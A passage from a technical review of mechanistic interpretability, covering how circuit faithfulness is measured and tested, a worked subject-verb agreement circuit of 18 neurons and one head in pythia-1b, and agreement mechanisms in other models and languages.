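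Edge ablation sometimes gives the lower score. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared it with a looser test that keeps every outgoing connection of any component where a circuit edge starts. On a task that involves copying a sequence, the looser test raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

As with patching scores, averaging before or after dividing can have a large effect on the result. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.0. Averaging each pair before dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 4.0/4.5, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. In the name-completion data, Miller and colleagues found a few prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, so a good average can come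 from errors that cancel out.

They also show that the choice of ablation partly determines which circuit is correct. Their example is a model built with Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer, so researchers know exactly how the model works. The model calculates what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. It needs one edge, from the input to an attention head, only for the position of each token. Position is the same in every prompt, so replacing the edge's activation with one from another prompt doesn't impair the model. Setting the activation to zero removes the position information and breaks the model. The edge therefore belongs in the circuit only if keeping track of position counts as part of the task.

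Earlier work tested three search methods against the circuit required under zero ablation, but the methods themselves substituted activations from other prompts or approximated the effect of doing so. None fully recovered that circuit. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it, and scored edges throughout, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

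In subject-verb agreement, swapping "key" for "keys" preserves the information that a verb comes next, since both prompts need one. A circuit that passes this test explains why the model predicts "is" rather than "are", or the reverse. To pass under zero ablation, the circuit would also have to contain the components that lead the model to predict a verb at all.

### Statistical tests of published circuits

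A score of 87% is hard to judge without knowing what other circuits would score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed three strict tests:

- Equivalence: with everything outside the circuit ablated, the circuit and the full model should each score higher on about half of the prompts. They allowed anything between 40% and 60%.
- Independence: with the circuit itself ablated, the remaining model's scores should be statistically independent of the full model's scores. Any relationship between them would mean that some information about the task remains.
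- Minimality: removing an edge from the circuit should change its score more than removing an irrelevant edge would. To estimate the effect of irrelevant edges, they added random paths to the circuit and removed edges from those.

They applied the tests to two Tracr models and to four circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers. The induction and docstring circuits come from small models, and the other two come from GPT-2 small.

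| Circuit | Task | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr circuits | reverse a sequence; calculate a proportion | passed | passed | passed |
| Induction | continue a repeated sequence | failed | passed | passed |
| Docstring | name the next argument in Python documentation | failed | failed | passed |
| Name completion | choose the right name | failed | failed | failed |
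| Greater-than | complete a range of years | failed | failed | failed |

Shi and colleagues found substantial failures on minimality. They could remove about half of the edges from the greater-than circuit and about 20% from the name-completion circuit without making either less faithful. However, their test removes one edge at a time, so it could also label two edges as unnecessary when they are only redundant with each other, like the two heads in the invented circuit.

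A circuit can fail the equivalence test even if its scores are close to the model's, because the test counts how often the circuit outscores the model but not by how much. A circuit that scored 1% below the model on every prompt would fail, while one that scored far too high on half of the prompts and far too low on the rest would pass. Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than usual, because a circuit passes when the data show no problem. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss real problems.

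Shi and colleagues also compared the four circuits with circuits built from random paths between the input and the output. The name-completion and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the model. The induction and docstring circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits 30% as large as their models. The published circuits are therefore flawed but far from arbitrary. Shi and colleagues call this comparison a test of sufficiency, which gives the word a third meaning.

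Ablating a circuit and measuring the damage turned out to be a poor test by itself. Ablating each of the four circuits did more damage than ablating random circuits of the same size drawn from the rest of the model. But for name completion and greater-than, ablating the circuit also did more damage than ablating the entire model, even though the circuit is only part of the model. This happened when the replacement activations came from corrupted prompts, but not with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues suspect that quirks of the test data are responsible.

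### Searching for prompts on which the circuit fails

The tests above mostly concern typical prompts. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the prompts on which circuits match the model worst. For each of three circuits, they paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted prompts. For each of the million pairs, they ran the model on the clean prompt with everything outside the circuit set to its value on the corrupted prompt, then measured the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's.

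| Circuit | Average | 99th percentile | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Name completion | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |

The name-completion circuit did worst on an ordinary prompt, "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model's top answer was "Tiffany", while the circuit's was "them". The greater-than circuit was more reliable, agreeing with the model on the most likely year even in its ten worst cases.

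uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that many of the failures on name completion involved a kiss or a necklace, and speculate that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Six of the ten worst cases fit this pattern, but the other four involved a basketball, and the dataset had only eight objects. The pattern is a reason for further tests and not yet an explanation.

Their method is also harsher than the usual one because they paired clean and corrupted prompts freely, so the two could differ in objects and places as well as names. Components outside the circuit could then introduce conflicting details that a matched pair would have held constant. Some of the divergence may therefore come from the mismatch between the prompts rather than from anything missing in the circuit.

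The worst case found in a test is more informative when more prompts are tested. If researchers test $n$ independent prompts, the probability that the worst result reaches the true 99th percentile is $1 - 0.99^n$. This is about 85% for 192 prompts, the number of pairs in the main test set of Yao and colleagues, and reaching 95% requires 299 prompts. Rarer failures require many more. The more cautious calculation by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso uses a value slightly above the percentile of interest instead of the single worst value. With this method, bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence requires about 31,000 prompts.

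### Whether the search finds the same circuit again

A circuit might pass all these tests and still depend on which prompts the search used. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this dependence for EAP-IG on three tasks, including subject-verb agreement. They bootstrapped the original prompts, drawing 100 new datasets with replacement so that each repeated some prompts and lacked others, and reran the whole search on each dataset.

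To compare two circuits, they used the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number that occur in either. Two circuits of 20 edges with 16 in common have 24 different edges between them, so their index is 16/24, or 0.67. Méloux and colleagues also measured circuit error, the proportion of prompts on which the circuit's output differs from the model's. The results for agreement were:

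| Model | Overlap between resampled datasets | Overlap between newly generated datasets | Circuit error with resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

On the agreement task, two resampled circuits of equal size would typically share about 80% of their edges in the two Llama models. Circuits for the other tasks were less stable in these models, with overlaps between 0.33 and 0.42. Across all models and tasks, overlap averaged 0.56 with resampling and 0.79 with newly generated datasets. Part of this gap may arise because a resample as large as the original dataset leaves out about 37% of the prompts, and so contains less variety.

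The agreement results warrant some caution. The Llama circuits disagreed with the model on most prompts, so they were poor circuits, and larger, more faithful ones may not be as unstable. The circuit found in GPT-2 small was the same every time, but the reported KL divergence between it and the model is exactly zero, even though their outputs differ on 8% of prompts. The two figures cannot both be exact, which casts some doubt on the perfect overlap.

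Some of the variation comes from the model rather than the search. When Méloux and colleagues measured each edge's effect exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the average effect. With gradient estimates, it often exceeded the average. They had the resources for exact measurements only on the name completion and greater-than tasks, so it is unclear how much an edge's effect varies on the agreement task.

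The search settings also affected which circuit was found. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, changing the estimator, the averaging or the ablation produced agreement circuits whose overlap with a typical circuit was as low as 0.53. Circuit error stayed between 0.73 and 0.76, so it gave almost no reason to prefer one of these circuits to another. But some structure did recur. Méloux and colleagues extracted 330 greater-than circuits from GPT-2 small under varied settings. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any of them, and four appeared in more than 80%.

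They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. The Llama agreement circuits do not meet this standard. When overlap is low, no single set of edges should count as the mechanism, though the circuits may still work the same way, since different sets of edges can be interchangeable.

### A checklist

For a proposed agreement circuit, a convincing report would include the following:

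- **Random circuits of equal size.** If the circuit has ten neurons at the subject's position, compare it with many random sets of ten neurons from the same layers and position. For a circuit made of edges, the random circuits should also connect the input to the output.
- **Held-out words and templates.** Keep some subject nouns and verbs out of the search altogether, and test at least one other construction, such as a relative clause between the subject and the verb.
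- **Worst-case as well as average scores.** Show the spread across prompts, list the worst failures, and give separate results for distractors that match the subject's number and those that don't. State how many prompts the worst case comes from.
- **Repeated extraction.** Run the search again on resampled prompts and with other reasonable settings. Report the overlap and how often each component appears, along with the faithfulness of the resulting circuits.
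- **More than one ablation.** Give results for mean ablation and for activations from the other prompt in the pair. Ablate edges if the circuit specifies edges, respect any token positions it specifies, and ablate parts of the circuit as well as the whole to look for backups. State the formula and the order of averaging.

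## A worked case in pythia-1b: from an agreement gap to 18 neurons and one head

Yao and colleagues applied most of the methods described so far to agreement in pythia-1b, and also tracked the mechanism during training. They used the prompt pairs described earlier, 400 for the search and 192 for testing. On the test pairs, the agreement gap, or average logit difference, was +3.48 for one prompt of each pair and −3.48 for the other, so changing the subject's number shifts the gap by 6.96.

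### Finding the head and the neurons

Yao and colleagues began the search with the 128 attention heads, calculating the necessity (from mean ablation) and sufficiency (from the swap) of each head's output at the last token. Ranked by the lower of these two scores, L13 H7 (head 7 in layer 13, counting both from 0) came first with 67%. L15 H2 came second with 14%, and no other head reached 7%.

They ranked the neurons with RelP, the variant of attribution patching that changes the rules of the backward pass. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already applied it to individual neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. Here, a neuron's score is its activation on one prompt times the gradient, averaged over the 400 pairs. Using the difference between the two prompts' activations instead gave the same top 50.

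Whether to block the gradient through other MLP layers had more effect. Yao and colleagues blocked it, which gives too little credit to neurons that act by activating later neurons. Without the block, a neuron and the later neurons it activates can all get credit for the same effect. The rankings with and without the block shared 42 of their top 50 neurons but only 356 of their top 1,024. All 18 neurons in the final circuit were in the top 35 of both rankings, so the choice matters more for a long list of neurons than for this short one.

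The next step was to find out which neurons work through which head. For a neuron $n$ before the last token, Yao and colleagues swapped in its activation from the other prompt, then repeated the swap while keeping what head $h$ reads from that position unchanged. The difference is the part of the effect that passes through the head:

$$\text{RSuff}_{n \to h} = \text{Suff}(n) - \text{Suff}(n;\, h \text{ blocked}).$$

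If a neuron's sufficiency falls from 4% to 1% when L13 H7 is blocked, three quarters of its effect passes through that head. For neurons at the last token, the researchers swapped the head's output and measured how much of the effect of the swap disappeared when they restored the neuron. In the fully trained model, most of the top-ranked neurons on either side of L13 H7 were on a path through it.

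They also added a few neurons by hand. An earlier analysis with distributed alignment search had found a single direction for the subject's number at each layer, but the direction seemed to change between layers as MLPs wrote more information about number. So they looked for neurons whose output moved along the next layer's direction when the subject changed from singular to plural. Together with the RelP results, this gave 21 candidates. They then removed three neurons one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal changed the circuit's scores least, which left 18.

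Yao and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure involved judgement calls and does not guarantee the smallest or best circuit. Eighteen is therefore a rough indication of how few neurons can produce most of the effect, not an exact count of the neurons the model uses.

### What the parts do

Ten of the neurons are at the subject's position, in layers 1 to 12. To see what activates them, Yao and colleagues ran the model on 447 singular and plural noun pairs and 144 other words, each after "The". The ten neurons' average activations ranged from 1.0 to 3.6 on plural nouns and were close to zero on singular nouns and words that are not nouns, so these neurons detect plurals. No neuron in this part of the circuit responds specifically to singular subjects.

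L13 H7 then carries the signal to the last token. Its output there has 256 dimensions before the model maps it back to the residual stream. Yao and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find one direction that accounts for essentially all of the head's effect:

| Part of the head's output | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| All 256 dimensions | 67% | 68% |
| One direction | 70.9% | 71.5% |
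| The other 255 dimensions | −4.5% | −3.3% |

The direction scores slightly higher than the whole head because the head's other dimensions slightly counteract it. Swapping the whole head has nearly the same effect, so the direction is unlikely to be a dormant pathway of the kind Makelov and colleagues described.

The other eight neurons are at the last token, in layers 14 and 15. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) explains that each layer's attention heads and MLP run in parallel in these models, so an MLP cannot read the output of heads in its own layer. Layer 14 is therefore the first whose neurons can respond to L13 H7. The table shows the eight neurons' average activations on the test prompts.

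| Neuron | After a singular subject | After a plural subject | Effect on the right verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| L14 n1160 | −0.06 | 2.88 | favours it |
| L14 n4146 | 1.67 | −0.05 | favours it |
| L14 n6888 | 0.95 | −0.11 | favours it |
| L14 n6221 | −0.05 | 0.69 | opposes it |
| L15 n2511 | −0.05 | 1.36 | opposes it |
| L15 n3382 | −0.08 | 1.22 | opposes it |
| L15 n6710 | −0.07 | 0.77 | opposes it |
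| L15 n2305 | 1.46 | −0.10 | opposes it |

Five of the eight neurons make the right verb less probable relative to the wrong one. Setting all five to their averages increased the agreement gap by 24.7%, to about 4.34. Yao and colleagues kept them because the aim was to represent the model's mechanism, not to maximize the gap. It is unclear why the model has these neurons. They may keep it from being overconfident, as Wang and colleagues suggested for the heads that oppose the right name in GPT-2 small, but these experiments do not test that.

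### How much of the gap the circuit accounts for

Setting the whole circuit to its average activations reduces the gap from +3.48 to +0.76, and swapping in its activations from the other prompt changes the gap to −2.29. The scores are therefore

$$\text{Nec} = \frac{3.48 - 0.76}{3.48} = 78\%, \qquad \text{Suff} = \frac{3.48 + 2.29}{3.48 + 3.48} = 83\%.$$

For comparison, Yao and colleagues scored every component that could have been in the circuit: L13 H7, all neurons in layers 1 to 12 at the subject, and all neurons in layers 14 and 15 at the last token.

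| Components | Gap after mean ablation | Necessity | Gap after the swap | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L13 H7 alone | +1.15 | 67% | −1.25 | 68% |
| The circuit | +0.76 | 78% | −2.29 | 83% |
| The full scope | +0.58 | 83% | −2.64 | 88% |

The circuit has about 94% of the scope's effect with only 18 of the scope's 114,688 neurons, or about one in 6,400. But the head alone accounts for most of that effect. Adding the 18 neurons raises necessity by 11 percentage points and sufficiency by 15. A good baseline would be the same head with 18 randomly chosen neurons.

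The combined score also provides little evidence about the ten neurons at the subject. The swap replaces the output of L13 H7 directly, so these neurons can add to the score only through routes that bypass that head. Intervening on subject-position neurons alone gives better evidence. About 31 of the top-ranked ones were enough to reach 50% on both measures.

In another test, Yao and colleagues left the circuit unchanged and replaced all the other MLP activations in the scope with those from random prompts. The average gap was 3.68 when the random prompt's subject had the same number and 3.54 when it had the opposite number. The neurons outside the circuit therefore seem to carry little information about number.

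High scores on these measures don't show that the circuit could produce agreement alone. Arora and colleagues ran a stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B, setting every MLP neuron outside the circuit to its average value, and needed about 200 neurons for near-perfect faithfulness on agreement. Needing only 18 neurons in pythia-1b doesn't mean its mechanism is simpler, because the tests and the required scores also differ.

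### Other sentences

The circuit also works on sentence types that played no part in the search:

| Prompts | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| No distractor | The guard | 67% | 78% |
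| Wikipedia sentences | The origins of Imagism | 73% | 82% |

The scores are lower without a distractor, possibly because the subject is the last token in those prompts, so the model does not have to carry the subject's number to another position.

Sufficiency was 82% with new subject nouns and 85% with new verbs. It stayed between 81% and 88% when Yao and colleagues added adjectives, a longer distractor phrase or an introduction such as "At the office".

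Adding an adverb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", reduces sufficiency to 42%. The model still handles these prompts well, with gaps of +3.70 and −3.87, but swapping the circuit's activations only reduces the gap to +0.56 without reversing the model's preference. Yao and colleagues suggest that the neurons at the last token may work only after a noun phrase. That can't be the full explanation, because the circuit works well on "The guard that the doctor liked", which ends in a verb. Swapping L13 H7 alone on the adverb prompts would help show whether the head or the later neurons are responsible.

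All these tests are in English, as is most of Pythia's training text. The tests provide no evidence about languages in which verbs agree in person or gender as well as number.

### How the circuit changed during training

Pythia-1b learned agreement early. At step 512 of 143,000, it got fewer than 2% of pairs right. By step 2,000, it got 99.0% right, with a gap of 3.21. Biderman and colleagues trained on about 2.1 million tokens per step, so the first 2,000 steps used about 4.2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. By the end of training, accuracy had fallen slightly to 94.8%, and the gap had grown to 3.48.

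The mechanism changed much more than the behaviour. The table shows how many top-ranked neurons at the subject's position are needed to reach 50% on both measures, and the lower of the two scores for each of three heads. The neuron counts are estimates because Yao and colleagues tested only powers of two and interpolated between them.

| Step | Subject neurons needed | L15 H7 | L15 H2 | L13 H7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
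| 2,000 | 555 | 49.4% | 30.7% | below 3.5% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

Most of the drop in the number of important neurons came before the leading head changed. By step 8,000 the count had fallen from 555 to 42, but L15 H7 was still the most important head. The count reached its minimum at step 18,000 and then rose somewhat. As L13 H7 took over, many of the important neurons that had worked through L15 H7 began to work through L13 H7 instead.

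The new route also seems to favour the verb in a different way. The heads used early in training were in layer 15, and no attention head or MLP can read the output of heads in that layer, so they must have acted on the logits directly. Two later MLP layers can read the output of L13 H7. At step 2,000, the highest RelP score of any neuron at the last token was about a fifth of the highest at the subject. By the end of training, it was 1.7 times the highest at the subject, which suggests that neurons at the last token became important later.

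Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tracked Pythia's circuits for four tasks, including agreement. They concluded that a model can keep the same algorithm while different heads take over its steps, but they tested this only on name completion. In pythia-1b's agreement circuit, the general plan of carrying number from the subject to the last token stayed the same, but the way the model turns number into a verb preference probably changed.

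### Ten runs of a smaller model

Yao and colleagues repeated the training analysis on ten versions of pythia-410m to check whether these changes were specific to one model. Nine of the versions come from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which retrained the model with different initial weights and data order. Median accuracy fell from 96.9% at step 2,000 to 91.7% at the end of training, while the median gap hardly changed, from 3.35 to 3.39.

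| Run | Neurons at step 2,000 | At step 50,000 | At the end | Leading head, step 2,000 and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 0 | 766 | 14 | 12 | L22 H11, same |
| Seed 1 | 462 | 12 | 6 | L19 H15, same |
| Seed 2 | 345 | 23 | 48 | L23 H10, L21 H9 |
| Seed 3 | 491 | 12 | 30 | L23 H11, L23 H0 |
| Seed 4 | 446 | 35 | 255 | L17 H8, L22 H6 |
| Seed 5 | 477 | 58 | 29 | L20 H15, same |
| Seed 6 | 569 | 9 | 8 | L21 H6, L22 H4 |
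| Seed 7 | 473 | 16 | 14 | L17 H3, same |
| Seed 8 | 467 | 15 | 14 | L22 H7, L16 H13 |
| Seed 9 | 472 | 36 | 58 | L23 H1, L16 H14 |

All ten runs needed fewer neurons at the end than at step 2,000, though the number did not always fall steadily. The leading head changed in six of them, moving to an earlier layer in three, as in pythia-1b, to a later layer in two, and within the same layer in one. The drop in the number of neurons therefore seems more general than any particular change of heads.

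Van der Wal and colleagues had identified seeds 3 and 4 as the only outliers among their runs, with lower benchmark scores and sudden spikes in training loss. The number of agreement neurons rose sharply when the loss spiked, around steps 83,000 and 123,000. In seed 3, none of the 12 neurons needed at step 50,000 were among the 30 needed at the end, yet agreement remained good throughout. Seed 4 lost much of its ability at agreement and relearned it, but training ended before the number of neurons could fall again.

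Yao and colleagues take the recovery as a sign of a general pressure towards fewer neurons. They speculate that the early, spread-out circuit acts as a scaffold for a more specialised one, but they have not tested this. Seeds 2 and 9 also needed more neurons late in training, even though neither was an outlier.

### Which of the three jobs the circuit explains

The model has to register the subject's number, carry it to the last token and favour the matching verb. The circuit explains the third step in the most detail, except after an adverb, where other components must produce much of the preference for the matching verb.

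The circuit also explains most of how the number gets to the last token, but L15 H2 provides a second, weaker route, and L13 H7 gets some of its information indirectly. Yao and colleagues traced where L13 H7 gets its information by swapping only what it reads from one position at a time. The subject accounted for 38 percentage points of the head's 68% sufficiency and the preposition for 18. (A caption describes these figures as fractions of the head's effect, but they match the heads' other scores only if they are fractions of the whole shift.) An earlier head must have copied the subject's number to the preposition, but the circuit includes neither that head nor any neurons at the preposition.

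More importantly, the circuit does not explain how the model distinguishes the subject from the distractor. Swapping what L13 H7 reads from the distractor had almost no effect, which is unsurprising because the distractor is the same word in both prompts. Pythia-1b's remaining errors all involve distractors of the opposite number, so the distractor's number may sometimes influence the prediction. Changing "cabinet" to "cabinets" and patching the head's queries, keys and values separately would test whether it does, and how the head selects the subject.

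How the model first represents number is also mostly unknown. The ten neurons at the subject strengthen a plural signal that the first MLP layer may create. Yao and colleagues excluded that layer because replacing its output at the subject with the average reduced the log probability of the correct verb by 0.82, while doing the same to layer 5 had almost no effect. They take this as a hint that the first MLP constructs the representation of number.

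The damage could also come from losing other information about the noun. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found that a head in Pythia-1.4B that helps turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" works on the first MLP's representation of the word. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that GPT-2 small's predictions improved slightly when the original embedding was deleted after the first MLP. Both results suggest that this layer provides a general representation of each word, and number would be only one part of it. A more specific test of the layer's role in number would be to swap its output between "key" and "keys" and measure the agreement gap instead of the right verb's probability.

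## Agreement circuits across models, languages and units of analysis

The pythia-1b circuit comes from one model and one language. Other researchers have looked for agreement mechanisms in GPT-2, BERT, Gemma and Llama models and in dozens of languages. Their counts of important parts range from one attention head to thousands of neurons, partly because they define "neuron" and "important" differently.

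### Early measurements on single neurons

In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) studied agreement with the mediation method that Vig and colleagues had used for gender bias. They tested five sizes of GPT-2 and two other transformers, Transformer-XL and XLNet, on 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures. In some structures the verb comes right after its subject, while in others adverbs, a prepositional phrase or a relative clause separate the two.

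Their measure starts from $y$, the probability of the wrong verb divided by that of the right one. They then change the subject's number but keep the same two verbs in the fraction, so a small $y$ should become a large one. The total effect is the relative change,

$$\text{TE} = \frac{y_{\text{swapped}}}{y_{\text{original}}} - 1 = e^{G} - 1,$$

where $G$ is the gap between the logit differences on the two prompts. In the running example, $y$ goes from 0.1 to 10, so the total effect is 99 and $G$ is 4.6. Because of the exponential, an average over prompts mostly reflects those with the largest gaps. Two prompts with gaps of 4 and 10 have an average gap of 7, but their average total effect is about 11,000, which corresponds to a gap of 9.3.

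Total effects in GPT-2 were between 1,000 and 5,000 when the verb directly followed the subject. Adverbs between the subject and verb raised them, while phrases containing another noun lowered them. The two smallest models had the largest effects after adverbs, so larger models did not always have stronger preferences. A few prompts with very confident predictions could account for this.

Finlayson and colleagues then set one neuron at a time to its value under the other prompt. Their neurons are single coordinates of a layer's output vector, not the MLP neurons discussed so far. In GPT-2 and Transformer-XL, the effects followed one pattern across layers when subject and verb were adjacent and another when anything separated them. Finlayson and colleagues interpreted the two patterns as two mechanisms. XLNet, which learns to predict words in many different orders, had only one pattern. Sentence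 structures that people would consider similar also shared more of their important neurons.

Finlayson and colleagues found no consistent results when they intervened on attention heads, which is surprising given how much one head matters in pythia-1b. If they replaced attention weights, as Vig and colleagues had, they would have missed any head that attends to the subject equally in both prompts but copies a different grammatical number from it in each.

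In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022) translated the English prompts into French, German, Dutch and Finnish. They tested multilingual BERT, a separate BERT-type model for each of the five languages, and XGLM, a multilingual model that predicts the next word. The same two patterns appeared in every language.

A single mechanism could produce both patterns. In a model that predicts the next word, a subject directly before the verb is itself the last token, so no head has to move its number to another position. The rest of the mechanism could still be the same as in longer sentences. This explanation does not work for BERT, where the information must always reach the blank. Mueller and colleagues leave open whether there is one mechanism or two.

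To measure overlap, they compared the 30 neurons with the largest effects for each structure. In English, different structures shared many of these neurons, but hardly any of them also mattered for two control tasks, completing common word pairs such as "police officer" and matching nouns with typical adjectives. Overlap between languages was much smaller. It was above chance for all structures in XGLM, but only for some long-distance structures in multilingual BERT. Even in XGLM, most of the important neurons were specific to one language.

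In multilingual BERT, changing the subject's number in simple sentences hardly affected the choice of verb, so the total effect was close to zero. But changing only the neurons that most favoured agreement produced an effect of about 340. Mueller and colleagues conclude that many neurons with weak opposing effects hide the model's sensitivity to syntax, and that behavioural tests therefore underestimate it. The way the neurons were selected may partly explain the larger effect, because choosing neurons for their effect on the output can separate signals that cancel when the model runs normally. A swap along a single direction can do the same.

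### A number direction in Gemma 2B

Ferrando and Costa-jussà later found a mechanism in Gemma 2B much like the one in pythia-1b. They took pairs of prompts from *CausalGym* in which a relative clause follows the subject, and patched clean activations into the corrupted run. Patching the residual stream at the subject in early layers restored the correct verb, and the effect moved to the last token at about layer 13. Some information about grammatical number also reached "that" and the verb of the relative clause. Among the heads at the last token, L13H7 had the largest effect, followed by L17H4, while L17H7 worked against the correct verb.

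L13H7 writes to the logits directly, but the later MLP layers contribute more, especially MLP13. (In Gemma, unlike Pythia, an MLP layer can read the output of the heads in its own layer.) Within MLP13, neuron 2069 contributes the most. It promotes "are" and "were" when its activation is positive, and the singular forms "is", "has" and "was" when its activation is negative. Negative activations also promote some plural forms in other languages, such as Spanish "continúan" and Italian "sembrano".

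The dot product of the head's output with the neuron's input weights was negative for singular subjects and positive for plural ones. Ferrando and Costa-jussà also applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the head's outputs. The first component clearly separated singular from plural. The head therefore writes the subject's number along a direction that the neuron can read. Measuring how much of the head's effect passes through the neuron would require a path patch from the head to the neuron.

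They then built similar prompts in Spanish. The same two heads helped and the same head opposed the right verb, although the last MLP layer contributed more than in English. To test whether the two languages share the number signal, they changed the output $h$ of L13H7 on Spanish prompts, using the first component $v$ from the English ones:

$$h' = h \pm \alpha v.$$

Adding the English direction changed the predicted Spanish verb from singular to plural, and subtracting it did the reverse. The other top predictions stayed mostly the same. Later layers thus respond to this direction in both languages. But Ferrando and Costa-jussà chose the strength $\alpha$ on separate validation data instead of using the value from an opposite prompt. A large enough $\alpha$ might change the verb even if the head's normal variation along $v$ were too small to do so. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence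 of the direction's normal effect than swapping natural values, as Yao and colleagues did in pythia-1b.

The main head in pythia-1b is also called L13 H7, but this is a coincidence. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, since swapping two heads along with their weights would not change the model's output. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found heads with a similar role in two other models, L22H6 in Gemma 7B and L19H3 in Gemma 2 2B. In Gemma 2 2B, the English direction reduced the Spanish logit difference for both singular and plural subjects but reversed the prediction only for plural ones. All three of their models belong to the Gemma family, and they warn that other families may differ.

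### Sparse features and plain neurons

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes a circuit of neurons hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activation $x$ as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

$$x = b + \sum_i f_i v_i + \epsilon.$$

Each feature has a fixed direction $v_i$ and a strength $f_i$, which is zero for most features on any given input. The term $b$ is the same for every input, and the error $\epsilon$ is the part of the activation that the autoencoder does not reproduce.

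In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained such autoencoders for Pythia-70M, with 64 times as many features as the activation has dimensions. They treated each feature and each error term as a component, used gradients to estimate its effect on agreement, and set everything outside the circuit to its average value. Fewer than 100 components accounted for most of the model's performance, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 to account for half. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues report the same sizes using RelP and the same autoencoders.

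This comparison favours the features. An error term counts as one component, but it is a whole vector and can hold as much information as hundreds of neurons. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the two are not comparable. They also found that removing the error terms for the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

Features are easier for people to interpret, which Marks and colleagues confirmed with human raters. Marks and colleagues also labelled the features in a circuit for agreement across a relative clause. Some detect the subject's number and promote matching verbs. Others detect the start of a relative clause or prepositional phrase and help move information about the subject's number to the end of that clause or phrase. The circuit for prepositional phrases was largely the same, while the one for adjacent subjects and verbs overlapped less, as in the earlier work on GPT-2.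 But to keep the labelling manageable, they limited the relative-clause circuit to 86 components, and its faithfulness was only 0.21.

Arora and colleagues argue that neurons had looked inefficient because of how researchers defined and ranked them. Marks and colleagues had counted the coordinates of attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream as neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations inside the MLP, before the output matrix maps them back to the residual stream. Each of these activations passes through its own nonlinear function, which favors aligning meaningful patterns with single neurons during training. Nothing comparable favors individual output coordinates. In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates. Ranking the neurons with RelP instead of integrated gradients closed the remaining gap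 with autoencoder features.

| Model | Unit | Circuit size | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | features and error terms | under 100 | more than half |
| Pythia-70M, relative clauses | features and error terms | 86 | 0.21 |
| Pythia-70M | output and residual coordinates | about 1,500 | about half |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MLP neurons | about 200 | nearly 1 |

Arora and colleagues tested both kinds of neuron in Llama, so the model is not the main reason for the gap between the last two rows. Their 200 neurons are not a complete mechanism. The attention heads ran normally in this test, so it does not show which heads carry the subject's number. The connections were also far less sparse than the neurons. Reaching a faithfulness of just over 80% took about 100,000 connections among the top 1,000 neurons.

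### Heads in 29 languages

Gidi and colleagues examined whether models use the same attention heads for agreement in different languages. They tested six models from the BLOOM, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Of their 29 languages, 24 change the verb in the contrasts they studied and four (Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish) do not. English is in between because it marks only the third person singular. For each contrast, such as "I" against "he", they patched every head from the clean run into the corrupted run on 50 prompts, and repeated this in the other direction.

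Gidi and colleagues scored each head with two measures. What they call minimal-pair recovery is the normalised recovery of the logit difference, and what they call target-logit recovery is the rise in the clean answer's logit alone. Each measure gives each language a map with one score per head. They took the absolute values of the scores and correlated the maps of different languages within the same model.

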